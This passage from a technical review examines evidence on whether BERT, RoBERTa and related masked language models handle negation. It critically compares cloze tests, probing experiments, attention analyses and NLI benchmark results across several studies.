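| Date of birth | 1,825 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.57 |
| Place of death | 765 | 21.7% | 13.2% | 0.87 |
| Wikidata, one-to-one (such as capitals) | 937 | 35.7% | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| Wikidata, many-to-one | 20,006 | 52.1% | 45.0% | 0.85 |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 13,096 | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.89 |
| Common sense | 2,996 | 34.9% | 31.3% | 0.89 |
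| Reworded quiz questions | 305 | 42.9% | 41.9% | 0.87 |

Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models poorly distinguish positive from negative sentences. The rank correlations fit that conclusion better than the top answers do. Weighted by the number of questions, BERT-large kept its top answer in only about 42% of pairs and BERT-base in about 47%. One version of ELMo, an older type of network they also tested, kept its top answer for 89% of the many-to-one facts.

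Negation can change a model's answer without improving it. When BERT-large's answer for the owner of Lexus changed from "Toyota" to "Ferrari", the negated sentence was true. But for birth dates, the overlap between answers with and without negation is close to zero because the phrasing is rare in ordinary text and the predictions were often nonsense. In other cases, negation raised the probability of a word that made the sentence false. BERT-large gave "fly" a higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can", and "Plato" a higher probability in "Platonism is not named after ___" than in the version without "not".

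The rank correlation is hard to interpret because most words can't complete either version of a question, so two rankings could agree closely just by putting the same unsuitable words at the bottom. After a reviewer raised a similar doubt, Kassner and Schütze tested it. For each question BERT-large had answered correctly, they picked another from the same template with a different answer, for instance by swapping Einstein for Newton, and compared the two rankings. Swapping the person changed the ranking significantly more than inserting "not" did, except for birth dates and the one-to-one facts.

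The check shows that the measure can detect a change of meaning, and that adding "not" usually changes the ranking less than changing the name does. It doesn't establish how much "not" should change the ranking, because the blank in "Einstein was not born in ___" still calls for a place, probably one connected to Einstein.

The same paper has a second test, called mispriming, which puts a wrong answer and a question mark in front of a question. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT-large answered "talk". The test used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly without the added word, so accuracy started at 100%. On the 7,034 many-to-one facts, a random word in front lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. A wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly lowered it by 60 points, and still by 41 with twenty filler sentences such as "Good to know" in between.

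BERT does respond to context. One stray word that a person would disregard can change its answer, often in cases where adding "not" doesn't. Later tests of negation place the forbidden word just before the blank, so a tendency to copy nearby words will also produce failures on them.

### Is "Birds cannot fly" a mistake?

Many words make "A robin is not a ___" true, so Ettinger didn't score BERT's accuracy on negative sentences and compared only the probabilities it gave to "bird" and "tree". Even that comparison tests whether BERT prefers the true completion, which isn't what it was trained to predict.

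Gubelmann and Handschuh argued that "Birds cannot fly" has plausible uses. Someone looking at an ostrich might say it as shorthand for "these birds cannot fly". It could also appear as a wrong option in an exam, or in a dialogue where the next speaker objects that they can. Gubelmann and Handschuh suspected that such contexts are more common than ones in which somebody remarks that birds cannot breastfeed, which is true but rarely worth saying. On this view, a model that fills in "fly" may have processed "cannot" correctly. It lacks the context that people assume by default when they read the sentence in isolation, something like a school biology lesson.

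This is a conjecture about how often people write certain things, and it isn't backed by counts. It could explain why "fly" remains the top prediction when "cannot" replaces "can". But for the probability of "fly" to rise, "Birds cannot" would have to be an even stronger cue for "fly" than "Birds can" is. It is also harder to imagine a context in which someone would naturally deny the link between Platonism and Plato.

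They addressed this by supplying the context within the test. In their test, "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail" is followed by "However, she does like to ___." Many verbs fit the blank, but "sail" is clearly wrong because it contradicts the first sentence. The test requires no knowledge of birds or capitals.

The test uses verbs selected separately for each model. The model first completes "Jessica is an architect and she likes to ___", and the verb it ranks first, 50th, 100th or 200th then goes into the test sentence. Combining 43 templates, 200 first names and 91 professions produced about 12 million sentences across the models. The score is the share of cases in which the model repeats the verb. Repetition is always an error after a negative first sentence but is acceptable after an affirmative one ("tries to sail as often as possible").

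The best model repeated the verb in about 8% of negative cases and 52% of affirmative ones. All the models in the main comparison except DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, repeated it less often in negative cases. Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that the earlier tests had mostly exposed the models' trouble with context, and that the best model understands negation.

That model, however, was a version of RoBERTa-large trained further on more than 300,000 Wikipedia sentences, selected because they contained a negation and a word like "but". Its 8% error rate is also an average over easy and hard cases. The rate was almost 14% when the verb was the model's first choice, and under 3% when it was a lower-ranked verb, which the model was unlikely to produce anyway. For a version of BERT-large with the same extra training, the corresponding rates were almost 40% and about 2%.

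When an irrelevant remark about the weather separated the two sentences, the best model's error rate rose to about 30%. When the second sentence was about somebody else ("Cleopatra does like to ___"), the RoBERTa models repeated the verb more than 85% of the time. This repetition is acceptable because there was no indication that Cleopatra dislikes sailing.

### A stricter version, with controls

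Kletz, Amsili and Candito replicated part of this experiment in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, a December 2023 workshop paper, and found two faults in the design.

The affirmative and negative versions differ in more than negation. The affirmative has "tries to sail as often as possible" where the negative has "doesn't like to sail", and words such as "so", "however" and "really" also vary. The replication left out "so" and "however", and these small words turned out to have a large effect. The table shows how often each model repeated the verb.

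| Second sentence | RoBERTa-large, affirmative | RoBERTa-large, negative | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to ___ | 44.2% | 27.3% | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| She does like to ___ | 31.8% | 25.1% | 91.8% | 58.3% |
| She really likes to ___ | 94.1% | 25.3% | 99.6% | 73.6% |
| She really does like to ___ | 99.8% | 55.9% | 100% | 96.3% |

In the negative column, every repetition is an error. BERT-large's error rate was 3.3% in the plainest version and 73.6% once the second sentence contained "really". Testing only one of these versions could therefore lead to the conclusion either that the model is excellent at negation or that "doesn't" has almost no effect on its predictions.

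The other fault is that the earlier test counted a model as successful when it avoided a verb after a negation, even if it wouldn't have used that verb in the affirmative baseline. With "She does like to ___", RoBERTa-large repeated the verb from the context in only 31.8% of cases. If the context says that Maria tries to "pad" as often as possible and the model answers "teach", then its failure to say "pad" when Maria doesn't like to pad doesn't show that it handled the negation.

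The new test fixes both problems. Its basic form is "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke" followed by "She is happy to ___". The researchers kept only combinations of name, profession and verb for which the model's top answer was the verb from the first sentence, so the repetition rate starts at 100%. They then made one change at a time and measured how often that verb was no longer the top answer.

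If only one of the two sentences is negative, the verb no longer fits, so a good model should stop predicting it. If both are negative ("who doesn't like to smoke", "She isn't happy to ___"), the verb fits again. A further control used "very" in place of "not", which gives the model no reason to stop predicting the verb. The number of combinations ranged from about 108,000 for RoBERTa-large to 364,000 for BERT-base.

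| Change | Should the verb go? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence negative | Yes | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| First sentence negative | Yes | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| Both negative | No | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "very" added | No | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

BERT-base fails outright. Adding "very" dislodged the verb seven times as often as making the same sentence negative. BERT-large's 44.7% looks respectable until one sees that "very" had nearly the same effect, so most of that change may have nothing to do with negation. RoBERTa-base passes one half of the test, with 66.9% against controls of 12.1% and 23.3%. (The running text of the paper gives lower figures for this model than its table does, but the verdict is the same.)

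RoBERTa-large performs best, and Kletz, Amsili and Candito credited it with some ability to capture what verbal negation means. They described its control results as small, but the 43.5% in the third row is not small. Comparing that row with the second still supports their conclusion. RoBERTa-large kept the verb in 17% of cases when only the first sentence was negative, and in 57% when a second negation was added. A model that merely switched verbs in response to any "n't" would not be expected to keep the original verb more often after a second negation.

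They also checked whether the models connect "she" with Jessica, because otherwise the negation gives them no reason to avoid the verb. The second sentence either repeated the name from the first or used a different one. When the first sentence was negative, RoBERTa-large dropped the verb in 64% of cases if both sentences were about the same person. If they were about different people, it dropped the verb in 2% of cases when the names had the same gender and 11% when they didn't. The comparison uses fewer items (about 4,400 to 5,100 with different names), but among cloze tests it is the best evidence that a plain masked model can apply a negation to the right person and not to others.

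RoBERTa-base had no such luck. Its 66.9% shrank to 12.6% once the name replaced the pronoun, so its apparent success depended on the wording.

Even RoBERTa-large still ranked the forbidden verb first in 35% of cases with the negation in the second sentence, and in 17% with it in the first. The researchers selected items separately for each model, using only those where the model already copied the verb. These made up about a fifth of the combinations for three of the models and 62% for RoBERTa-base. The mispriming results suggest that such items are hard because the forbidden word appears in the context. The test also covers only one pair of sentence frames and one kind of negation, in English.

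### More models and more sentences

In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran Ettinger's sentences on several other families of models. BERT again scored 100% on affirmative sentences and 0% on negative ones, as did DistilBERT. RoBERTa-large scored 66.7% and 33.3%. The researchers reported that RoBERTa-large changed its predictions in 33% of cases and took this as a sign that masked language modelling might be able to teach sensitivity to negation.

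The scores don't support that. RoBERTa-large's scores add up to 100%, so by the arithmetic above, "not" caused as many wrong reversals as right ones. If it reversed the ranking in six of the 18 pairs, three of the reversals were right and three were wrong. The totals for all the models in the comparison lie between 83% and 111%, so no model's right reversals outnumbered its wrong ones by more than two.

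The RoBERTa figures also look odd. RoBERTa-large had the right category among its top five words in 94.4% of affirmative sentences, yet it apparently gave an unrelated category a higher probability in a third of them. For both to be true, words like "tree" would have to score higher than "bird" in at least five sentences where "bird" was in the top five. RoBERTa's vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a space before it, and a program that looked up the wrong entry would produce this kind of mismatch. BERT's vocabulary works differently, and its scores show no such problem. It's impossible to tell from the published numbers whether that happened, but they are a poor basis for calling RoBERTa either sensitive or insensitive to negation.

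Lialin and colleagues also describe a version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT with fewer parameters, that scored 27.8% on the negative sentences without any grasp of negation. It answered "vegetable" both for what an ant is and for what an ant is not. A model that often completes affirmative sentences incorrectly will complete some negative ones correctly by accident.

Another of their tests puts the negation in the blank. In "It was ___ sane, it was really insane", the model has to choose between "not" and "really". RoBERTa-large chose correctly 74.4% of the time, the best result of 29 models. BERT-large scored 51.0%, and always giving the more common answer would score 50.2%. RoBERTa-large also did better than BERT on the Self-Contained test.

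Punctuation also affected the results. On Ettinger's common-sense sentences, BERT's accuracy was 53% with a full stop after the blank and 3% without one, and the researchers saw a similar trend on the negation set. Ettinger had included the full stop, so a missing one doesn't explain the zero she reported.

The earlier set had only 18 pairs, so Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) built two larger ones in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*. They made 770 pairs from a template and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, write another 750. They checked GPT-3's sentences by hand and discarded nearly nine in ten, mostly because they were duplicates. They measured sensitivity as the share of pairs in which adding "not" changes the model's top answer.

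| Model | Original 18 pairs | 770 template pairs | 750 GPT-3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.7% | 53.5% | 35.9% |
| BERT-large | 33.3% | 53.5% | 40.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 66.7% | 64.4% | 71.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 50.0% | 64.5% | 69.5% |

Small test sets may have skewed the earlier findings. BERT's results on the larger sets differ greatly from those findings and fit the negated LAMA results, where BERT-large changed its top answer in about 58% of pairs. In the larger sets, BERT fills the blank the same way with or without "not" for roughly half the sentences, although popular summaries state this as a general rule.

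But a changed answer can still be false. When "not" was added to the sentence about a robin, BERT-large's top answer changed from "bird" to "robin", which makes the sentence false, yet this measure would count the change as sensitivity. Shivagunde and colleagues didn't report how often the models gave the true completion of a negative sentence a higher probability than the false one, which was Ettinger's main result.

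Their template also lets the article differ within a pair. If one sentence ends in "is a ___" and the other in "is not an ___", a model that follows the a/an rule has to change its answer, regardless of how it handles "not". BERT's answers almost always agree with the article, and "animal", which takes "an", was the most frequent category in the GPT-3 set, so the differing articles could noticeably inflate the figures.

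Their criticism of the original set also needs qualifying. They calculated its statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference, as 0.01. That figure is for telling the two best models apart by their affirmative scores, which were at or near 100% for several models. It doesn't apply to the contrast between 18 out of 18 and 0 out of 18 within a single model. Among the new sets, the GPT-3 pairs had a power of 1.00 for comparing models, while the template pairs had only 0.04.

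The two papers, which share three authors, also report different change rates for the original 18 pairs. The rate for RoBERTa-large is 33% in the first paper and 50% in the second. For the ALBERT model that predicted "vegetable", it is 5.5% in the first and 55.6% in the second. The papers may define a changed prediction differently, or one may contain a mistake. Either way, these rates are too unstable for ranking models.

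Two annotators completed 100 sentences from each of the new sets. Their answers matched the expected word 58.5% of the time on the template set and 45.5% on the GPT-3 set, while the best model's top answer matched about 40% of the time on both. Even for short sentences about categories, people often choose a word other than the expected one.

### A wrong answer is not the same as no response

A cloze test can measure how often, on a given set of sentences, a pretrained network gives the highest probability to a word that the context has ruled out. This rate doesn't show whether "not" had any effect on the network, since "not" can greatly lower the word's probability and still leave it the highest.

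*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) measures the accuracy of left-to-right models separately from how strongly they respond to negation. Accuracy is the share of prompts in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one. The models had low accuracy but consistently responded to the negation. The researchers argue that the models react to negation internally without the change reaching the output. These results come from a different type of network than masked models, but they show that a model can have low accuracy on negated prompts and still react clearly to them.

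Cloze scores also may not predict how an encoder behaves in use. A classifier built on BERT uses the network's internal vectors, not its predictions for blanks. If a pretrained model puts "bird" after "A robin is not a", its vectors could still contain enough information about "not" for a classifier to learn from.

Nearly all the cloze evidence on masked encoders comes from BERT, RoBERTa and related models from 2018 to 2020. Published cloze results on negation are hard to find for newer encoders such as ModernBERT, which came out in December 2024. The encoders in Tan and Blanco's September 2026 study of negation were still BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, tested after fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large's lead over BERT on the Self-Contained test suggests that changes in training can help even when the objective stays the same, but we can't infer ModernBERT's score from that. Testing ModernBERT would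 be easy, since Kletz, Amsili and Candito have released their test and it requires no training.

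## Traces of negation inside the model

When BERT ranks "bird" above "tree" in "A robin is not a ___", its internal vectors may hold no record of "not", or they may hold one that has little effect on the predicted word. Fine-tuning can teach the model to use an existing record, but if there is none, it has to create one.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers look for such records with probes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes the usual procedure. A researcher freezes the model's weights, runs labelled sentences through the model and collects the vectors it produces. A small separate classifier, the probe, then learns to predict a property of each sentence, such as the tense of its main verb, from the vectors alone. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about that property.

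A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the property it detects. Ravichander and colleagues trained models for NLI on about 70,000 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. A probe for tense on one of these models was still right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. These networks were older than BERT, but *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap in BERT between what a probe can detect and what the model uses.

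Their method removes a property from the model's vectors and checks whether its predictions get worse. They train a linear classifier to find the property, delete the directions it relies on, and repeat until no such classifier does better than always giving the most common answer. BERT then predicts words from the remaining information. Deleting part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) lowered its accuracy on masked words from 57.0% to 33.3%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. A probe could also find where phrases begin with 85.5% accuracy, yet deleting that information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one percentage point. BERT may have used that information in earlier layers, since the deletion affects only the vectors that feed the final prediction.

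### Words that need a negative context

"Any" and "ever" are negative polarity items, words that normally need a negation or a similar context. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is fine, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. The word that permits them, here "n't", is the licensor. The polarity item must be in the licensor's scope, which is why "Any cookies haven't been eaten" sounds wrong. Questions, conditionals and words like "only" can also be licensors.

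In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) generated 136,000 sentences covering nine kinds of licensing context and tested BERT-large on them in five ways.

| Method | What BERT has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | After fine-tuning, label each sentence acceptable or not | Perfect on kinds of context it was trained on, much worse on some new ones |
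| Strict pairs | Label both sentences of a minimal pair correctly | Near perfect when the pair differs in the polarity item, weaker for licensor and scope |
| Lenient pairs | Score the acceptable sentence of the pair higher | Near perfect throughout |
| Cloze | Give the acceptable word a higher probability, without fine-tuning | 76–93% for the polarity item, very uneven for the licensor |
| Probe | Have vectors that reveal licensor, polarity item and scope | Near ceiling for the licensor, inconsistent for scope |

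The probe suggests that BERT registers a licensor much more reliably than what the licensor applies to. On the lenient test alone, BERT would appear to have mastered these words. Its good score for licensors is less impressive than it looks, because a baseline that ignored word order also reached the ceiling. That baseline could have succeeded just by learning which words tend to occur near "any". BERT did beat the baseline at finding scope, which requires at least some information about word order.

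The cloze test couldn't cover scope, because moving "any" to another part of the sentence changes more than one word, but it does show the pretrained network using negation. BERT was especially accurate at choosing the licensor in sentences with "not", as its training objective would suggest. *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (Jumelet and Hupkes, 2018) had already found some sensitivity to scope in an older type of network, using the same kind of word. These results concern only grammar, and a model could handle "any" perfectly yet fail to capture that "not" makes a true sentence false.

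### Scope or closeness?

In their study of negation scope, Kletz and colleagues tested how far the trace of "not" spreads to other words. They took 40,000 sentences with exactly one "not" and 40,000 without, picked one word piece at random from each, and trained a probe to predict from its vector whether the sentence contained "not". They excluded the vectors of "not" itself and of auxiliaries such as "did", which would have revealed the answer in "didn't". The probes were right 72–77% of the time for the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. So a probe can often detect from the vector for "leave" in "She did not leave" that the sentence contains "not".

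If encoders represent scope, this trace should be stronger in the words that the negation applies to. But those words also tend to be close to "not", so the researchers compared words inside and outside the scope at equal distances from "not", in about 34,000 new sentences. Words in scope gave better predictions, by an average of 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points depending on the model, but distance mattered far more.

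Another probe had to predict whether a hidden word was of the "any" or "some" type, again from the vector of a different word. It did better with words in the scope of "not", by 1.4 points in RoBERTa-base and 8.7 in RoBERTa-large. The advantage also appeared to the left of "not", where "any" is hardly ever possible, so it only partly matches the grammar.

The researchers then repeated the first experiment on RoBERTa-large with words that have nothing to do with negation.

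| Word to detect | Overall accuracy | Advantage of being in the same clause (or scope, for "not") |
|---|---|---|
| not | 76.6% | 2.6 points |
| often | 77.1% | 5.5 points |
| house | 79.1% | 4.7 points |
| wrote | 81.2% | 3.3 points |
| big | 75.2% | 1.1 points |

A vector evidently carries traces of neighbouring words in general, and these traces are stronger within a clause. The trace of "not" is no stronger than that of "house", so the apparent information about negation scope may just be information about clause boundaries. The comparison isn't exact, because the scope of "not" was defined a little more narrowly than a clause. The "any" and "some" experiment, where RoBERTa-large had its 8.7-point advantage, also had no such control. That advantage could reflect something specific to negation, and RoBERTa-large also did best on the Self-Contained test.

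### Attention to the cue

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between words. For each word i, a head gives every word j in the text a weight. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

where q and k are vectors that the head computes for each word. The weights for word i add up to one, and they determine how much each word contributes to its new vector.

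Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, tested whether some attention heads encode negation scope by having the words in scope attend mostly to the cue. Each head can then serve as a scope detector without training, by marking a word as in scope if its largest attention weight falls on the cue. They scored the heads on Sherlock Holmes stories with hand-annotated scopes, using precision (the share of marked words that are in scope), recall (the share of in-scope words that are marked), and F1, which combines the two.

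| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every word as in scope | 34.0 | 100.0 | 50.7 |
| BERT-base, average of 144 heads | 49.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| BERT-base, best head | 76.2 | 41.5 | 53.8 |
| BERT-large, best head | 74.9 | 28.3 | 41.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, best head | 92.9 | 19.1 | 31.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, best head | 66.7 | 21.3 | 32.3 |

BERT-base seems to have one attention head that tracks the scope of negation, though incompletely. It is the only model tested with a head that beats marking everything as in scope, and the margin is just three points. The same head also came first on a separate set of reviews, which makes it less likely that one of the 144 heads simply did well by luck. Scope also explained far more of the head's attention to the negation cue than distance did.

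After fine-tuning on 662 annotated negations with the cue marked in the input, all four models found scope with an F1 above 92. BERT-base's best attention head rose to 67.7 as a scope detector, but stayed at about 53 when the model instead memorised arbitrary labels for words. In the two large models, learning scope improved the average head no more than memorising arbitrary labels did. These models must have learned scope mostly in some other way, so weak attention to the cue is poor evidence that a model lacks information about scope.

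Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*. They plotted the average attention in each layer and saw that words like "not" received more of it only in the middle layers. They also found that when a predicted word was closely related to the subject, its vector tended to have little similarity to those of the function words in between. They inferred that related content words leave "not" with little influence on the prediction. This fits the cloze failures, but an average over a layer can hide a specialised head, and later layers can retain information about "not" without attending to it again.

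### True and false sentences

Information about "not" reaches the last layer. In *Probing Negation in Language Models*, Singh, Goel and colleagues averaged the last-layer vectors of each sentence and trained a linear probe on 500 examples. The probe detected "not" with 98% accuracy in RoBERTa and in DeBERTa, a later encoder. When they replaced "not" with three random letters, the probe's accuracy fell to chance, so it wasn't just responding to an extra word. The task was easier than Kletz and colleagues' because the average includes the vector of "not" itself.

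Their next experiment tested whether the vectors separate true sentences from false ones. It used facts such as "Germany is a member of NATO", false versions such as "Germany is a member of OPEC", and the negations of both. The table gives the probes' accuracy on new sentences.

| Probe and training sentences | RoBERTa, affirmative | RoBERTa, negated | DeBERTa, affirmative | DeBERTa, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
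| Linear, 1,000 affirmative | 78% | 26% | 76% | 26% |
| Linear, 1,000 negated | 26% | 79% | 28% | 76% |
| Linear, 7,000 of each | 68% | 66% | 67% | 64% |
| Non-linear, 7,000 of each | 85% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

The probe's 26% score on negated sentences shows that it is reliably wrong, since a probe that detected nothing useful in them would score about 50%. It tends to label "Germany is not a member of NATO" true and "Germany is not a member of OPEC" false. It detects whether Germany and NATO are associated, and adding "not" barely changes its answer.

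The mixed training matters because a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can classify them by whether their terms match. A sentence in this set is true if its terms match or if it is negated, but not both. A linear probe that gets matching and negation as two separate signals can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, or 75%. The linear probes scored below that. The non-linear probes did better, but they can combine the two signals themselves, so their success doesn't show that the encoder had done so. *BERTNOT*, a version of BERT with extra training to change its answers after "not", gave much the same results.

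Singh and colleagues joined pairs of sentences and found that a linear probe could distinguish contradictory pairs, such as "Germany is a member of NATO. Germany is not a member of NATO.", from pairs that agreed. The probe was 94% accurate for RoBERTa and 98% for DeBERTa, and they took this as evidence that encoders can reason about contradictions. But every contradictory pair contained one "not", while the agreeing pairs were exact repetitions and contained either none or two. The probe could have separated them even if the vectors encoded only whether there was exactly one "not".

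An encoder may keep the two signals apart because MLM training doesn't reward truth, and the association between Germany and NATO helps fill blanks whether a sentence is true or false. Singh and colleagues suggest another reason, that training text rarely makes clear who or what a sentence is about. They illustrate this with invented probabilities for two boys.

| | Fruit | Vegetables | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
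| First boy likes to eat | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| First boy does not like to eat | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second boy likes to eat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second boy does not like to eat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "The boy likes to eat ___" (average) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| "The boy does not like to eat ___" (average) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For each boy, adding "not" changes the top answer. A model that can't determine which boy is meant should answer "fruit" with or without "not". It may then also ignore "not" in the sentences about Germany and NATO, where doing so is wrong. Singh and colleagues haven't tested this.

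The separation also appears outside encoders. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that in two left-to-right models, a truth probe trained on simple statements mistook true for false and false for true on negated ones, although other probes could recover their truth perfectly.

### From a trace to a use

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) provides the most direct evidence that an encoder can use negation internally. Its test relies on "not" reversing entailment. Holding flowers entails holding plants, so not holding plants entails not holding flowers. BERT-base, fine-tuned on a standard inference dataset, got 94.4% of such pairs right without "not" and 2.2% with it. After further training on negated pairs built around other nouns, it got 90.0% of the negated test pairs right.

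To find out how, they ran the retrained BERT on one pair and replaced one internal vector with the same vector from another pair. If that vector stores which noun is more general, and the network then reverses the relation when there is a "not", the swap should flip the answer exactly when the more general noun comes first in one pair and second in the other. They made about 7 million swaps at one promising location and found four groups of examples, the largest with 98, in which every swap had the predicted effect. Random effects would almost never produce groups that large. The groups cover a small part of the 2,678 examples, though the search could have missed bigger ones.

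The claim that MLM doesn't teach negation is therefore too broad. Pretraining gives an encoder a lasting record of "not" and some of its grammar. These experiments don't find a judgement of truth that already takes "not" into account, but a modest number of labelled examples can teach a model to reverse at least one kind of inference. Pretraining still matters for that, since BERT trained only on the negated pairs reached 96.7% with its pretrained weights and 62.3% without them. Geiger and colleagues attribute the difference to what BERT had learned about the nouns in pretraining, which leaves the labelled examples to teach it how "not" affects them.

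## Negation after fine-tuning: inference, question answering and retrieval

In practice, an encoder's handling of "not" matters most after fine-tuning. If the model fails at that stage, pretraining may have left too little information about negation in its vectors, the labelled examples may not have required the model to use that information, or both. Researchers can separate these causes by varying the pretraining and the examples one at a time. If models with different pretraining fail alike after training on the same examples, the examples are the more likely cause. If a small number of new examples fixes the failure, pretraining had already supplied most of what the model needed.

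### Benchmarks that seldom depend on "not"

Standard NLI benchmarks do little to make a model learn negation. In 2020, Hossain and colleagues examined three of them and found negation in 7.2% of the sentences in RTE (5,767 sentence pairs), 1.2% in SNLI (about 569,000 pairs based on picture captions) and 22.6% in MNLI (about 432,000 pairs from ten genres). The figure for SNLI is low because captions mostly describe what is in a picture.

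They also took 100 pairs containing a negation from each benchmark and checked whether removing it would change the correct label. The label stayed the same in 76% of the RTE pairs, 52% of the MNLI pairs and 48% of the SNLI pairs. For example, "performing with a baton" entails "doing things with a baton" whether or not the man is wearing a shirt. Since each pair has two sentences, at most about 2.4% of SNLI pairs contain a negation, and it affects the label in roughly half of those. A model that ignored "not" would therefore lose little more than one percentage point on SNLI, so fine-tuning also provides little incentive to learn negation.

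The negations that do occur can train a model to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, because crowd workers who have to contradict a sentence often just add the word. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which adding negation words to the second sentence of SNLI pairs cut accuracy to almost zero when the right answer was entailment or neutral. Such a model reacts to "not" regardless of what the word applies to.

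To test negation where it matters more often, they picked 500 pairs from each benchmark, negated the main verb of the first sentence, the second or both, and labelled the 4,500 new pairs by hand. One SNLI pair gave these versions:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers | Two people are near the computers | Entailment (original) |
| Two people are not working on computers | Two people are near the computers | Neutral |
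| Two people are working on computers | Two people are not near computers | Contradiction |
| Two people are not working on computers | Two people are not near computers | Neutral |

They then fine-tuned models on each original benchmark and tested them on the original and the new pairs. In a further experiment, they added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the other 30%.

| Accuracy | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
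|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original pairs | 66.1% | 89.9% | 83.2% |
| BERT, new pairs | 57.6% | 44.4% | 63.9% |
| BERT, new pairs, after training on others like them | 83.8% | 69.1% | 66.4% |
| RoBERTa, original pairs | 75.8% | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| RoBERTa, new pairs | 62.5% | 51.9% | 66.7% |
| RoBERTa, new pairs, after training on others like them | 88.2% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| Always giving the most common label, new pairs | 78.9% | 56.5% | 39.3% |

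Without the extra training, RoBERTa and XLNet both did worse on the new RTE and SNLI pairs than a program that always gives the same answer. This weakness doesn't show in scores on the original benchmarks. RoBERTa was right on 91.7% of the SNLI test pairs that already contained a negation, the same as on SNLI as a whole. XLNet, which has a different pretraining objective, scored within two points of RoBERTa on all three sets of new pairs, so masked language modelling can't be the only cause.

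The effect of the extra training is harder to interpret. On RTE, the improved scores are only five to nine points above the 78.9% for always answering "no entailment", so the models may partly have learned which answer is now most common. On SNLI, the improved scores are well above what always giving the most common answer would achieve. On MNLI, scores hardly improved, and Hossain and colleagues suggested that these models may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation in such varied text. The roughly 1,050 new pairs may instead have had little influence among hundreds of thousands of old ones, but the same number helped a lot on SNLI, which is even larger.

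*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* reports a rerun with RoBERTa-large, without extra training on negation. The larger model scored 84.7% on the negated pairs from RTE, 69.9% on those from MNLI and 56.0% on those from SNLI. It did no better on the negated SNLI pairs than always guessing the most common label, although it scored 93.1% on ordinary SNLI.

In 2022, Hossain and colleagues extended the analysis to eight benchmarks for other tasks. They called a negation important if removing it changes the right answer. In WiC, a test of word meanings, and WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, no negation was important. A third benchmark had no negations to examine. The table covers the other five, with RoBERTa's scores after fine-tuning on each. The scores are F1 averaged over the labels, except for STS-B, which is scored by correlation with human ratings. The number of important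 cases was calculated from the percentages they published.

| Benchmark and task | Unimportant negations | Important cases | Score, unimportant | Score, important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, multiple-choice questions | 45.1% | about 101 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 63.0% | about 97 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| STS-B, similarity of two sentences | 95.6% | about 10 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
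| QQP, spotting duplicate questions | 97.4% | about 26 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| QNLI, whether a text answers a question | 97.7% | about 20 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The largest drops rest on very few examples. QNLI has only about 20 cases where the negation matters, so one answer changes accuracy on them by five points. In the 2025 rerun, scores on these cases ranged from 0.65 for BERT-base to 0.80 for BERT-large. The results for film reviews and multiple-choice questions are more reliable. The score of 0.86 on reviews where the negation matters is also fairly good, so a fine-tuned encoder can evidently learn that "not the ultimate gangster movie" is a complaint.

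### A failure that a thousand examples repair

Results from ordinary and targeted training differ most on Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), the source of the earlier example about holding flowers and plants. Geiger and colleagues took sentences from SNLI, replaced one noun with a broader or narrower one, and used each pair in both directions. One direction is always an entailment and the other is neutral, so guessing scores 50%. In 1,202 of the 2,678 examples, the noun is in the scope of "not", which reverses which direction is the entailment. All the replacement nouns occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words can't explain a failure.

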